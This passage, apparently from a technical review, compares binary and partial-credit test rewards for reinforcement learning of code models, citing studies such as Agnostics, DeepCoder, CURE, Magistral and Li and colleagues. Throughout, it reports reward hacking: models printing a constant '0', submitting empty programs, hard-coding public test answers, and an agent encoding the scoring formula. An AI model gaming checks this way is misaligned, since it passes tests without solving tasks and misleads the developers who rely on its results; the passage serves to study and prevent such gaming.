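| Always prints "0" | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Empty file | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The slow program's scores depend on the grader treating a timeout as a failed test. If the grader treats it as a runtime error instead, the fixed ladder gives the slow program −0.6, less than an empty file gets. This could happen, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues list timeouts among the errors.

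*SecureCodeRL* calculates the total reward as 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times a security score, which comes from a tool that scans the code for risky patterns. An empty file contains no such patterns, so it would receive the full security score and earn 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64 in total. The constant program would earn just over 0.90.

Sijwali and Saha report no check for gaming. They evaluated each model on 20 prompts and counted how many programs had valid syntax, how many passed at least one test and how many passed the security scan. The best model trained with reinforcement learning wrote valid Python for 60% of the prompts, compared with 45% for a baseline that had only supervised training. It passed at least one test on one prompt, while the other models passed none. A program that gives the same output for every input can also pass a test, so this result doesn't show that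 the model was solving problems.

Two other problems limit what the pilot can show. It has no run with a binary reward, a comparison that Sijwali and Saha list as still to do. The mean total rewards they report, 0.40 and 0.41, are lower than the staged formula allows. If 60% of the programs have valid syntax and all of them pass the security scan, the mean should be at least 0.47, so the evaluation may have used a different functional score from the one the paper describes for training.

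Developers can make it harder for a model to collect staged credit without doing the work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write programs that load a dataset, train a predictor on it and submit predictions. Their reward starts at −10 and adds 0.1 for each progress message the program prints, such as one confirming that it has loaded the data. A separate, frozen copy of the model inserts the print statements because, the researchers warn, the model in training would otherwise learn to print the messages without carrying out the steps.

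Yang and colleagues also kept the partial credit small. The messages track about five steps, so a failed program can't get much above −9.5, while a valid submission gets its actual score, generally between −1 and 1. On the three tasks they show, average scores rose faster with partial credit than without it. Without it, some runs never produced a valid submission. In another case, the agent skipped machine learning, coded the scoring formula into its program and searched the test inputs for the phrase that scored best. They blame the lack of intermediate feedback for this, so too sparse a reward can also lead to gaming.

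### The Agnostics experiment

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of a staged reward. They used GRPO to train models in programming languages that are rare in training data, and graded each program only by what it printed. Their main runs used a binary reward. For comparison, they trained the same model, Qwen3 4B, to write Lua and changed only the reward for programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer, from 0 to 0.2. A full pass still earned 1.

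They ran this version twice and evaluated it on two sets of problems, counting only programs that passed every test.

| Training reward | Held-out Codeforces problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| 0.2 for a wrong answer, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| 0.2 for a wrong answer, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

During training, the total reward from 0.2 scores grew faster than the total from full passes. When the researchers read the programs, they often found that the model had called its answer a "draft" and then written code that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed "0".

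GRPO can reinforce a program that earns 0.2 as strongly as one that earns 1, because it scales each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose that in a group of 32 rollouts, the number these researchers used, 8 print a wrong answer and 24 crash. Under the binary reward, all 32 score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the 8 wrong programs each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had solved the problem and the rest had failed, and this would be true even if the partial reward were 0.01.

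Correct solutions don't necessarily outweigh this. If one program in the group is correct, 15 print a wrong answer and 16 crash, the correct program gets +4.72 and each wrong one gets +0.40. Together, the 15 wrong programs get an upward push of about 6.1, which is more than the correct one gets.

Printing "0" is also the safest way to get the 0.2. A real attempt in an unfamiliar language can crash or run out of time, which earns nothing. Suppose a real attempt solves the problem 5% of the time, prints a wrong answer 45% of the time and crashes the other 50%. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.14, while printing "0" gets 0.2 every time. If real attempts never crashed or timed out, they would always earn at least as much as printing "0". This reward is therefore most dangerous for a model that still has trouble writing code that runs, which is also when designers are most tempted to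 use it.

The LiveCodeBench scores are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also report 15 other Lua runs from a search over training settings, which scored between 19.40 and 21.98. The main run's 23.00 is the highest of the sixteen. Two of the 15 used the same group size and sampling temperature as the main run and scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the second partial-credit run, at 20.16, did better than one of them. Some of the search seems to have used an earlier version of the training problems, so the comparison is only approximate. Both partial-credit models also solved far more problems than the untrained model, which solved 11%.

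The finding rests mainly on the Codeforces gaps of 9 and 11 percentage points, or roughly 10 and 12 of the 105 held-out problems. The programs the researchers read offer a direct explanation for these gaps. However, the comparison has only one binary run, and the search over settings has no Codeforces scores to show how much ordinary runs differ.

The same researchers tried giving a partial reward to programs that passed only the public tests. They give no scores for this version, but they report that models were very likely to exploit both kinds of partial reward, by writing empty programs or hard-coding answers to the public tests, and they kept the binary reward.

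These results are stronger evidence against staged rewards than against pass-rate rewards. In this experiment, a program that always output 0 received a reward of 0.2 without passing any tests. A pass-rate reward would give it only the fraction of tests whose answer is 0, which is very small on most programming problems. But the experiment also shows that a model will find a constant program and keep using it when the reward makes that worthwhile. On a yes/no task, a program that always outputs the more common answer would get at least 0.5 under a pass-rate reward, 2.5 times the reward exploited here.

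### Whether partial credit makes outright cheating less attractive

Partial credit should arguably reduce full-pass exploits. Under the binary reward, a program that legitimately passes nine of ten tests earns 0 and an exploit earns 1, so cheating gains a full point. Under the pass-rate reward, the same program earns 0.9, so cheating gains only 0.1.

Whether that difference survives depends on the algorithm. Take a group with three honest programs that each pass nine tests and one exploit that passes all ten:

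| | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit's reward | 1 | 1.0 |
| Each honest program's reward | 0 | 0.9 |
| Exploit's advantage under RLOO | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| Exploit's advantage under GRPO | +1.73 | +1.73 |

RLOO keeps the difference, so partial credit cuts the push towards the exploit to a tenth. GRPO removes it entirely. If a share $p$ of a group earns $b$ and the rest earn a lower reward $a$, the mean is $a+p(b-a)$ and the standard deviation is $(b-a)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The higher-scoring rollouts therefore get

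$$A=\frac{(1-p)(b-a)}{(b-a)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

and the gap $b-a$ cancels. Some variants of GRPO avoid this. Dr. GRPO, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, describe it, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so a small gap in reward stays small.

With standard GRPO, partial credit does reduce the exploit's advantage when the honest programs earn different scores. If the other three programs in the group pass nine tests, one test and none, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The exploit's advantage is then +1.10 and the nine-test program's is +0.88, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under the binary reward. The model still learns to cheat from this group, but it also learns from the best honest attempt. As training goes on and the honest programs become more alike, the exploit's advantage rises back towards +1.73. That would fit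 the results from Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, where partial credit lowered the first exploits' average advantage but left the final amount of hacking almost unchanged.

Where partial credit weakens the push towards exploits, it also weakens the push towards correct programs, because the reward can't distinguish the two. If the fourth program in the table's group had been the model's first correct solution, RLOO would have given it +0.10 instead of +1.00. A pass-rate reward without GRPO's division gives very little credit for fixing the last bug, which is often the one that matters to a user.

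The argument also covers only exploits that pass every test. Partial credit creates a new reason to cheat because it rewards incomplete exploits. If the ten tests are public, a program that hard-codes the answer to one test earns 0.1, and each additional hard-coded answer adds another 0.1. The model can learn to hard-code all ten over many updates, earning a higher reward with each answer it adds. Under the binary reward, hard-coding earns nothing until a single rollout includes all ten answers.

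## Which reward the open training recipes chose, and why

Developers who publish a full training recipe usually state the reward in a sentence or two, and some explain why they chose it. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue most explicitly for the pass/fail reward in *DeepCoder*. They thought partial credit might teach a model to collect reward for public tests and easy cases. Other teams chose the pass rate because it gives the model more to learn from.

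### DeepCoder

DeepCoder-14B-Preview is an open model with 14 billion parameters that Together AI (a company that hosts AI models) and Agentica (an open-source reinforcement learning project) released in April 2025. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that already reasoned at length before answering, and trained it for two and a half weeks on 32 H100 processors.

The training set has about 24,000 programming problems from three public collections. The team removed duplicates and any problem whose official solution failed its tests. They also required at least five tests per problem, because they had found that fewer tests tended to encourage hacking, where the model would recognise common test cases and print memorised answers.

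A program gets 1 if it passes every selected test and 0 if it fails any of them or isn't in a properly marked code block. Each test has a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. Some problems have hundreds of tests, which would take too long to run, so the team used only the 15 with the longest inputs, assuming these are the hardest.

Luo and colleagues write that a reward of $K/N$ for passing $K$ of $N$ tests "may lead to reward hacking", with the model printing the answers to public tests or writing programs that pass only simple edge cases. This is a prediction, since they don't report a run with partial credit. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* presented it as a result, saying that the reward system, together with the good training data, "prevents" such tricks.

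The hacking the team did observe is a reason to use more tests, whether the reward is pass/fail or partial credit. If a problem has only two tests, a program that stores both answers gets full marks either way.

The stated reason matters less for problems with many tests, because only those with the 15 longest inputs are used. Contest examples and simple edge cases are usually short, so few would be selected from hundreds of tests. A program that handled only such short cases would then earn little even under a pass-rate reward. The worry applies mainly to problems with between 5 and 15 tests, where every test is used.

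Using only 15 tests also makes it easier to get a full pass without solving the problem. Suppose a prime-testing problem has 200 test numbers drawn at random from near $10^{18}$, all about equally long, so that length is a poor basis for choosing among them. A program that always prints "No" would pass all 200 less than 1% of the time, but would pass 15 about 69% of the time. The rule can also miss bugs that appear only on short inputs, such as treating 1 as a prime.

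The binary reward was less sparse in DeepCoder's run than it would be for a weak model. The average training reward rose from 0.6 to 0.7, so the model passed every selected test in roughly 60% of its rollouts near the start. Many groups of rollouts would have contained both passes and failures, and a rare exploit would have been reinforced alongside many genuine solutions. DeepCoder is therefore weak evidence about how a binary reward would affect a model that solves 2% of its training problems.

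### Other recipes that require every test to pass

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model trained on the same 24,000 problems but starting from Qwen3-14B. A program gets +1 if it passes all the tests and −1 if it gives a wrong answer, takes more than 15 seconds or uses more than 4 GB of memory on any test. Nous Research ran every test supplied with each problem, hundreds on average, instead of selecting 15.

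Replacing 0 with −1 doesn't change the advantages here, because all three training algorithms that Nous Research tried normalize rewards as GRPO does. It would double the advantages under RLOO.

Nous Research doesn't discuss partial credit, but one of its engineering ideas points to a practical advantage of the binary reward. The grader could run the three to five hardest tests first and stop as soon as a program fails one, saving hundreds of further runs. A pass-rate reward needs the result of every test. (Nous Research kept a simpler setup because starting a separate container for each test cost too much.)

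It also found that Qwen3-14B solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 problems in every rollout. These groups of rollouts give no training signal under a pass-rate reward either, since every program in them scores 1. Partial credit can restore a signal only to groups in which every program fails, and for a strong model on this dataset, those may be the minority of groups without a signal. Nous Research suggests removing the 10,000 problems before training, and dropping others once the model always solves them.

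*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the reasoning model that made this kind of training widely known, is less exact about its reward for code. Its training data includes 17,000 contest problems, where solutions must pass a set of hidden tests, and 8,000 bug fixes, where the corrected programs must pass all their unit tests. The paper specifies a reward of 1 or 0 for mathematics and a binary reward for multiple-choice science questions, but for code it mentions only feedback from running predefined tests. The most natural reading is that a program earns the reward only if it passes every test.

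The paper does say that its developers used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks because they had found that neural reward models, which learn to score answers, are open to hacking in large training runs. This is a reason to run tests instead of asking another model to judge the code, whether the reward is binary or based on the pass rate.

*DeepSeek-R1* also adds a format reward, with the same weight as the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning between the required tags, so a rollout can earn credit without a correct program. The format reward cancels out under GRPO when every rollout in a group uses the tags. But if all 16 programs in a group fail and two rollouts omit the tags, the other 14 each get an advantage of +0.38 for their formatting, and the two get −2.65.

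Three months after DeepCoder, its developers used the binary reward again for an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. This time they chose it "to keep things simple", according to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025). The agent gets 1 if its final code passes a selected sample of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The sample includes tests that failed before the official fix and tests that passed before it and must still pass.

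A stronger argument for the binary reward on these tasks, which Together AI doesn't make, is that a pass-rate reward can give a high score to an agent that changes nothing. That agent still passes every test that passed before. If a sample has 18 such tests and two that fail because of the bug, the agent would get a reward of 0.9.

The DeepSWE team had other problems with the binary reward. The agent improved little on two other collections of bug-fixing tasks they tried, and often every attempt at a task failed. They also noticed that an agent can pass all the tests by accident, for instance by fixing the bug in its first ten steps and then editing unrelated files. Rewarding that attempt reinforces the pointless edits too. They therefore excluded from the update any attempt that ran out of time, steps or space, even if its code would have passed, so the agent earned reward only for work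 it deliberately submitted.

*Orchard* (2026), a more recent open recipe for software agents, also starts with a reward of +1 only if the agent's final patch passes a hidden test suite. A patch that passes only some of the tests earns nothing from them. Its developers call this signal faithful but incomplete, since it can't distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one. They therefore add a second score between 0 and 1, which a language model assigns after reading the agent's whole attempt. This score rewards habits such as writing a test that reproduces the bug and taking failures seriously. However, the DeepSeek-R1 team avoided neural judges of this kind for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking.

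### Recipes that pay for each test

PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same reward and the same 25,300 mostly competition-level problems. It gives the usual reason for this choice of reward, that the fraction provides a denser learning signal than a strict pass/fail reward.

According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), PRIME's model learns both from its test score and from rewards that a second model estimates for the steps within an answer. PRIME compares rollouts as RLOO does, so a program that passes one more test than the others is reinforced only slightly.

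*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. The model was trained on about 4,500 of the easier problems in the CodeContests collection. A program's reward is the number of the dataset's own tests that it passes. Because CURE normalizes rewards within each group, this count gives the same advantages as the fraction of tests passed.

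The researchers' reason is that passing more tests reflects "greater correctness and generalizability". Their mathematical analysis covers only how reliably a count of passed tests ranks a correct program above an incorrect one. When the tests are right, the binary reward does this equally well. The analysis doesn't cover how to rank two incorrect programs, which is where the two rewards differ.

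CURE warns that the number of tests passed can mislead on tasks with only two possible outputs, although the warning concerns tests that the model wrote itself. CURE also tries to prevent gaming by the test writer. If a test earned reward just for accepting every correct program, it could be trivial, so the reward also depends on how many incorrect programs the test rejects. For this purpose, a program counts as correct only if it passes all the dataset's tests, even though the programs themselves earn reward for each test they pass.

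Part of DeepCoder's objection no longer applies if passing public tests earns no reward. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), the model can revise its program over several turns. After each attempt it sees one public test that the program failed, but its reward is the pass rate on hidden tests. Copying the public answers into the program therefore doesn't raise the reward unless the hidden tests repeat those inputs, though a program that always gives the same output can still earn partial credit.

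*RefineRL* (2026) calls the pass-or-fail reward standard for training code models but uses a different one. It runs the tests in order, counts how many a program passes before its first failure, and squares the resulting fraction. If $k^*$ is that count and $|T|$ is the number of tests,

$$R=\left(\frac{k^*}{|T|}\right)^2$$

With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.19. The researchers aim to make easy early tests worth less and to encourage complete solutions.

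If the ten tests in the prime example run in the order of the table's columns, the slow honest program passes five before it fails and earns 0.25. The constant program passes three and earns 0.09. This correctly ranks the slow program higher, which the plain pass rate doesn't. But the near-miss, which is the closest to correct, fails the first test and earns 0. The rewards also depend heavily on the order of the tests. If the large numbers came first, the slow program would earn nothing.

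### The recipes side by side

| Recipe | Date | Reward for the program | Tests used | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Probably 1 or 0 for passing every test, plus a format reward | Predefined tests | Learned reward models are open to hacking |
| DeepCoder | April 2025 | 1 or 0 | At least 5 per problem; the 15 longest inputs if there are many | Partial credit may lead to hacking |
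| CURE | June 2025 | Number of tests passed, normalized within the group | All the dataset's tests for the problem | More passes reflect greater correctness |
| DeepSWE | July 2025 | 1 or 0 | A selected sample | Simplicity |
| NousCoder-14B | Undated; cites work from October 2025 | +1 or −1 | All, hundreds on average | The problems have verifiable answers |
| *RefineRL* | April 2026 | Squared fraction passed before the first failure | In order | Later tests should count for more |
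| *Orchard* | May 2026 | +1 for passing every test, plus a judge's score for the process | A hidden suite | Passing tests can't show whether a fix is robust |
| *Listwise Policy Optimization*, following PRIME | May 2026 | Fraction passed | A suite for each problem | A denser signal |

The starting model's ability alone doesn't explain the choice. CURE's developers rewarded the number of tests passed for all three of their models, though two initially solved 21% and 26% of the held-out CodeContests problems and the third, Qwen3-4B, already solved 53%. The DeepSWE team kept the binary reward even though some collections of tasks gave their agent few successes to learn from.

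### Why the benchmark scores don't settle it

DeepCoder's best-known result is its rise from 53.0% to 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The size of the gain depends on how many tokens the model may write for each problem:

| Limit on the answer's length | Starting model | DeepCoder |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 50.2% | 45.6% |
| 32,000 tokens | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| 64,000 tokens | 53.0% | 60.6% |

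At the shortest limit, DeepCoder does worse than the model it started from, because its longer answers often get cut off. At 32,000 tokens, it scores 4.9 percentage points higher than that model. Raising the limit to 64,000 adds another 2.7 points to DeepCoder's score without further training, but doesn't improve the starting model's score.

The team attributes DeepCoder's ability to use longer answers to two other parts of the recipe. They raised the length limit during training from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and they excluded answers cut off at the limit from the updates so that the model wasn't penalised for thinking at length. They also removed two standard terms from the training objective and let the updates raise the probability of unlikely tokens further than usual. According to the model card on Hugging Face, they filtered some of the problems by difficulty before training. All of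 these choices could affect the score, and the published results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

NousCoder-14B shows a similar pattern. Its score on a later version of LiveCodeBench rose from 60.79% to 63.35% with a limit of about 41,000 tokens per answer, and reached 67.87% with a limit of about 82,000. More than half of the headline gain of 7.08 points therefore appeared only with the longer limit. Nous Research lists the same score for the untrained model at both limits, so it may not have tested that model at the longer one. If so, some of the gain could come from the extra length alone.

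The pass-rate recipes also have good scores. CURE's 14-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 points on an older version of LiveCodeBench, rising from 33.5% to 40.5%, while DeepCoder gained 7.6. These similar gains don't show that the two rewards work equally well, because the starting models, training problems and benchmark versions all differ. CURE also trained its model to write tests, which may have helped it write programs. Its developers compared several versions of their method, including one that trained the model only to write programs, but none used a binary reward for programs.

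The scores also can't show how much gaming each reward caused. LiveCodeBench counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test, and a model gains little there from answers it hard-coded for its training problems. Gaming during training would therefore appear only as a smaller improvement, which is hard to separate from everything else that affects the score. *X-Coder* found hard-coded answers by reading hundreds of its model's programs. Testing DeepCoder's reason for rejecting partial credit would require reading the programs of two models trained from the same start, one with each reward.

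## What controlled comparisons found

Several research teams have run controlled comparisons, training the same model twice from the same start and changing only the reward, from binary to some form of partial credit. Nearly all of them scored their models on held-out problems and didn't look for gaming, so their results mostly show which reward produces better programs rather than which produces less gaming.

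### Magistral

The French company Mistral ran an early comparison while building its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) lists partial credit among the approaches the company tried and dropped. Mistral's standard reward gives 0.1 for an answer in the right format and another 0.9 if the program passes all of 20 tests. The grader picks these tests at random from the problem's suite and uses the same 20 for every program in a group. For the comparison, Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps and based the reward on the fraction of tests passed instead.

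In Mistral's comparison, training was faster with partial credit than with pass/fail rewards. Mistral discards any group of rollouts that all receive the same score, and partial credit cut the amount of discarded data to a third. But the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its answers grew longer more slowly during training.

The slower growth could explain part of the lower score, because the researchers also found that reward tended to rise with the length of a model's answers. It could also be a result of partial credit, because a model that already earns most of the reward for an incomplete solution has less to gain from reasoning for longer. The researchers suggest that partial credit gives a false signal by rewarding incorrect programs, and that minor differences between implementations may change the reward too much. They didn't test either explanation.

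GRPO's tendency to magnify small differences in reward is probably not the cause. Mistral's version divides by the spread of rewards across a much larger batch of rollouts rather than within each group, so small differences stay small.

The 2% loss is small, about a tenth of the gain in another of Mistral's experiments, where training on code alone raised a 24-billion-parameter model from 22.7% to 42.7% on LiveCodeBench. The researchers describe one ablation and report no repeats. They compared the models after the same number of steps. If the binary run had to generate more programs to fill each batch, partial credit would look better in a comparison after equal computing time.

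### Four matched pairs of runs

Li and colleagues made a much more thorough comparison. They trained on 3,521 problems (2,641 from a LeetCode collection and 880 from LiveCodeBench) and tested on 403 more recent problems from the same two sources. Each run used 64 problems a step for 768 steps, so it went through the training set about 14 times. Both runs in a pair generated the same number of programs, so the comparison is also fair in that respect.

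The experiments used GRPO to compare pass/fail and partial-credit rewards on three models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, which both reason at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't. The comparison was repeated with RLOO on the DeepSeek model. Each pair of runs differed only in the reward.

To score a trained model, they had it write 16 programs for each test problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. If $c$ of $n$ programs pass, the estimate for that problem is

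$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ all fail. A problem with one correct program in 16 contributes 6.25% to pass@1 but 100% to pass@16. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@16 measures how many it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
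|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The two rewards give nearly equal pass@1 results in three of the four pairs, and the binary reward is 2.2 points ahead in the fourth. On pass@16 the binary reward is ahead in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The results for 4 and 8 programs fall in between, and the binary reward also has the higher average in every pair.

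The pass@16 gaps amount to only 7 to 9 problems out of 403. For the first pair, Li and colleagues list which test problems each model solved. Both models solved 216 and neither solved 164. The binary-reward model alone solved 15, and the pass-rate model alone solved 8. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 23 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

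The agreement across all four pairs makes the result only somewhat more convincing. If the choice of reward made no difference, four independent pairs would still agree by chance one time in eight, and these pairs aren't fully independent, since they share the same test problems and two of them share a base model. Li and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. The safest conclusion is that the pass-rate reward brought no lasting benefit in this setting and may have slightly reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

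With GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the pass-rate reward had a clear lead early in training, but the lead shrank until the two runs were level. A short run might therefore show a benefit that disappears in a longer one. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The two rewards also taught this model to solve almost the same training problems. Both GRPO runs solved 2,650 of the 3,521 and neither solved 774, so they agreed on 97%. The other 97 problems split 52 to 45. If partial credit helped the model learn hard problems on which a binary reward gives no signal, the pass-rate run should have solved a good number that the binary run never did. (Two runs with the same reward would also disagree on some problems, so even this small difference may be chance.)

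Li and colleagues kept the training settings fixed to isolate the effect of the reward, and they list the lack of separate tuning as a limitation. The pass-rate runs learned from more groups at each step, so a different learning rate might have suited them better.

### Two attempts to improve the pass rate

If the plain pass rate gives too much credit for easy tests, giving hard tests more weight might help. Li and colleagues tried this with

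$$R_{\text{reweight}}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s_k(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is larger for harder tests. To estimate difficulty, they had three models of different strength attempt every problem and recorded how often each test was passed, counting the stronger models' results more heavily. They then sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard thirds.

Their other variant used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. They wanted to use partial credit while full passes were rare and drop it before it pulled the model away from complete solutions. They tested both variants with GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

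| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate, hard tests weighted more | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Pass rate, then binary | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Neither variant improved on the binary reward. Weighting the tests produced about the same result as the plain pass rate. The run that started with partial credit and then switched to the binary reward scored within one test problem of the all-binary run, so the early partial credit caused no visible lasting harm. The two variants differed by about ten test problems, too few to show that switching is better than weighting.

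The weighted reward follows an idea from Xiaomi's MiMo model, whose reward also bases the credit for each test on its difficulty. Xiaomi hasn't published all the details, so Li and colleagues describe their version as a best-effort approximation. Its failure to help therefore doesn't show that MiMo's own reward fails.

### Why a denser reward didn't help

The models often received partial credit, so a lack of it doesn't seem to explain this result. If a program that failed one test usually failed them all, nearly every pass rate would be 0 or 1, and the pass-rate reward would be little denser than a pass/fail one. Li and colleagues checked the groups in which at least two rollouts had different rewards. In 77.5% of these groups, the pass rates took three or more different values, and 47.2% of the individual rewards were strictly between 0 and 1.

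The researchers then tested whether partial credit pushed the model towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and looked for tasks on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test, where partial credit should help most. They asked a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to solve each task and kept the 392 it solved. They never trained on its solutions.

For each task they made a single small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and measured how much it changed the log-probability of the correct solution $y^*$:

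$$\Delta=\log\pi_{\theta'}(y^*\mid x)-\log\pi_{\theta}(y^*\mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's parameters before and after the update. A positive $\Delta$ means the update made the correct solution more likely. The values of $\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero. When the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct solution, with a reward of 1, to the group, the values rose noticeably under both rewards.

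The shift after adding the copy is unsurprising, because the copy closely resembles the solution whose probability was measured. The result without the copy is more informative. The pass-rate reward did hardly better than a binary reward, which produces exactly zero change for these groups.

A first-order approximation shows what a value near zero means. If $\eta$ is the size of the update and $N$ the number of rollouts,

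$$\Delta\approx\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,c_i,\qquad c_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The number $c_i$ measures how much making program $y_i$ more likely also makes the correct solution more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the sum of $A_i c_i$ is $N$ times the covariance between $A_i$ and $c_i$. It is positive only if programs with higher pass rates also tend to have higher $c_i$. In most of these groups, that relationship was apparently weak or absent.

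Li and colleagues also applied the update from one program at a time for 20 randomly chosen tasks. Within many groups, some programs' updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely. They interpret this as the programs' effects conflicting and cancelling out. Mixed signs alone are weak evidence for that, and the near-zero total is stronger evidence. Mixed signs can occur even if the pass rate ranks the programs perfectly. If every program in a group resembles the correct solution to some degree, all the $c_i$ are positive, and any program with a below-average reward will push the correct solution's probability down.

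The test has two other limits. It tracks the probability of only one correct solution, written by a different model, so it would miss an update that made only other correct programs more likely. It also doesn't explain why the pass-rate reward led early on. If groups without a full pass contribute almost nothing, the lead must have come from groups that did contain one, from many tiny gains adding up, or from improvements the test can't detect.

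### How often the pass rate ranks programs wrongly

To see why higher pass rates were such poor guides, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program from the 392 tasks with the correct solution and identify its errors. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on heuristics, overfitted the tests, or was too slow.

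On 318 tasks, the group contained both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 tasks (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, so the update reinforced the harmful program and discouraged the helpful one.

In one of their examples, the task is to build a new grid in which each entry is the product of all the *other* numbers in a given grid, taken as a remainder after division by 12,345. One rollout multiplied all the numbers together and divided the result by each entry in turn. This requires the full product, because dividing after taking the remainder generally gives wrong answers. On a large grid the product becomes so big that the program runs out of time, so this method can never pass the large tests, but the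 program still passed 84% of the tests. It therefore earned a higher pass-rate reward than another program that contained a logic error but that Li and colleagues considered a better starting point.

The pass rate is unreliable but not worthless. In the other 202 tasks with both kinds of program, the best helpful one passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. If scores were random and the two kinds were equally common, the best harmful program would pass more tests about half the time, so the observed 36.5% is better than chance.

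The 57.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because a group of 16 programs counts if it has even one badly ranked pair. Suppose a group contained four helpful and four harmful programs, and each one's advantage were positive or negative at random. The chance that at least one harmful program got a positive advantage and at least one helpful program got a negative one would be $(15/16)^2$, or about 88%.

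The labels also depend on the judge. The original prompt showed DeepSeek-R1 each program's pass rate, which could have influenced its verdict. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with that number removed, with stricter instructions, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of tasks in which the best harmful program came out ahead stayed between 29% and 37%, so that result is fairly solid. The share with conflicting advantages ranged from 57% in the original analysis down to about 22%, so it is only a rough estimate. They don't report checking the labels against human reviewers.

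### Mixed results for agents

Li and colleagues used only self-contained Python tasks from programming contests. They note that the rewards might behave differently for software agents, which work on real projects over many steps. Some results with such agents favour partial credit.

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix C and C++ projects that fail to compile. They had no unit tests to run during training, so they based the reward on the compiler and a second model, Kimi-K2.5, which judged whether the repair did the same thing as a known correct one. Their layered reward gave 0 if the project still didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled but the judge rejected the repair, and 1 if the judge accepted it. The binary version gave 1 for an accepted repair and 0 for everything else.

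Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct was first trained for 239 steps with the layered reward, and training then continued from that point with each reward in turn. On 400 held-out failures, the layered run produced correct repairs for 48.0% and the binary run for 47.5%. The same judge decided which repairs were correct. Two human reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 400 of its verdicts and agreed with 90% of them. The difference between the runs is two repairs, which is far too small to favour either reward.

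The two models differed more on other measurements. The layered model's repairs compiled 86.3% of the time and its attempts to edit a file succeeded 81.1% of the time, compared with 84.3% and 71.7% for the binary model. The binary model also ended fewer of its attempts properly. These differences somewhat support the researchers' claim that the middle level of reward keeps training stable, but that level had little effect on the number of correct repairs.

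Both runs began with the layered reward, so the comparison doesn't cover the early stage, when correct repairs are rarest and the middle level should matter most. The researchers got a larger improvement by keeping the layered reward and having the judge score each step of an attempt, then using those scores to decide which steps the update should affect most. This raised the success rate from 48.0% to 53.0%.

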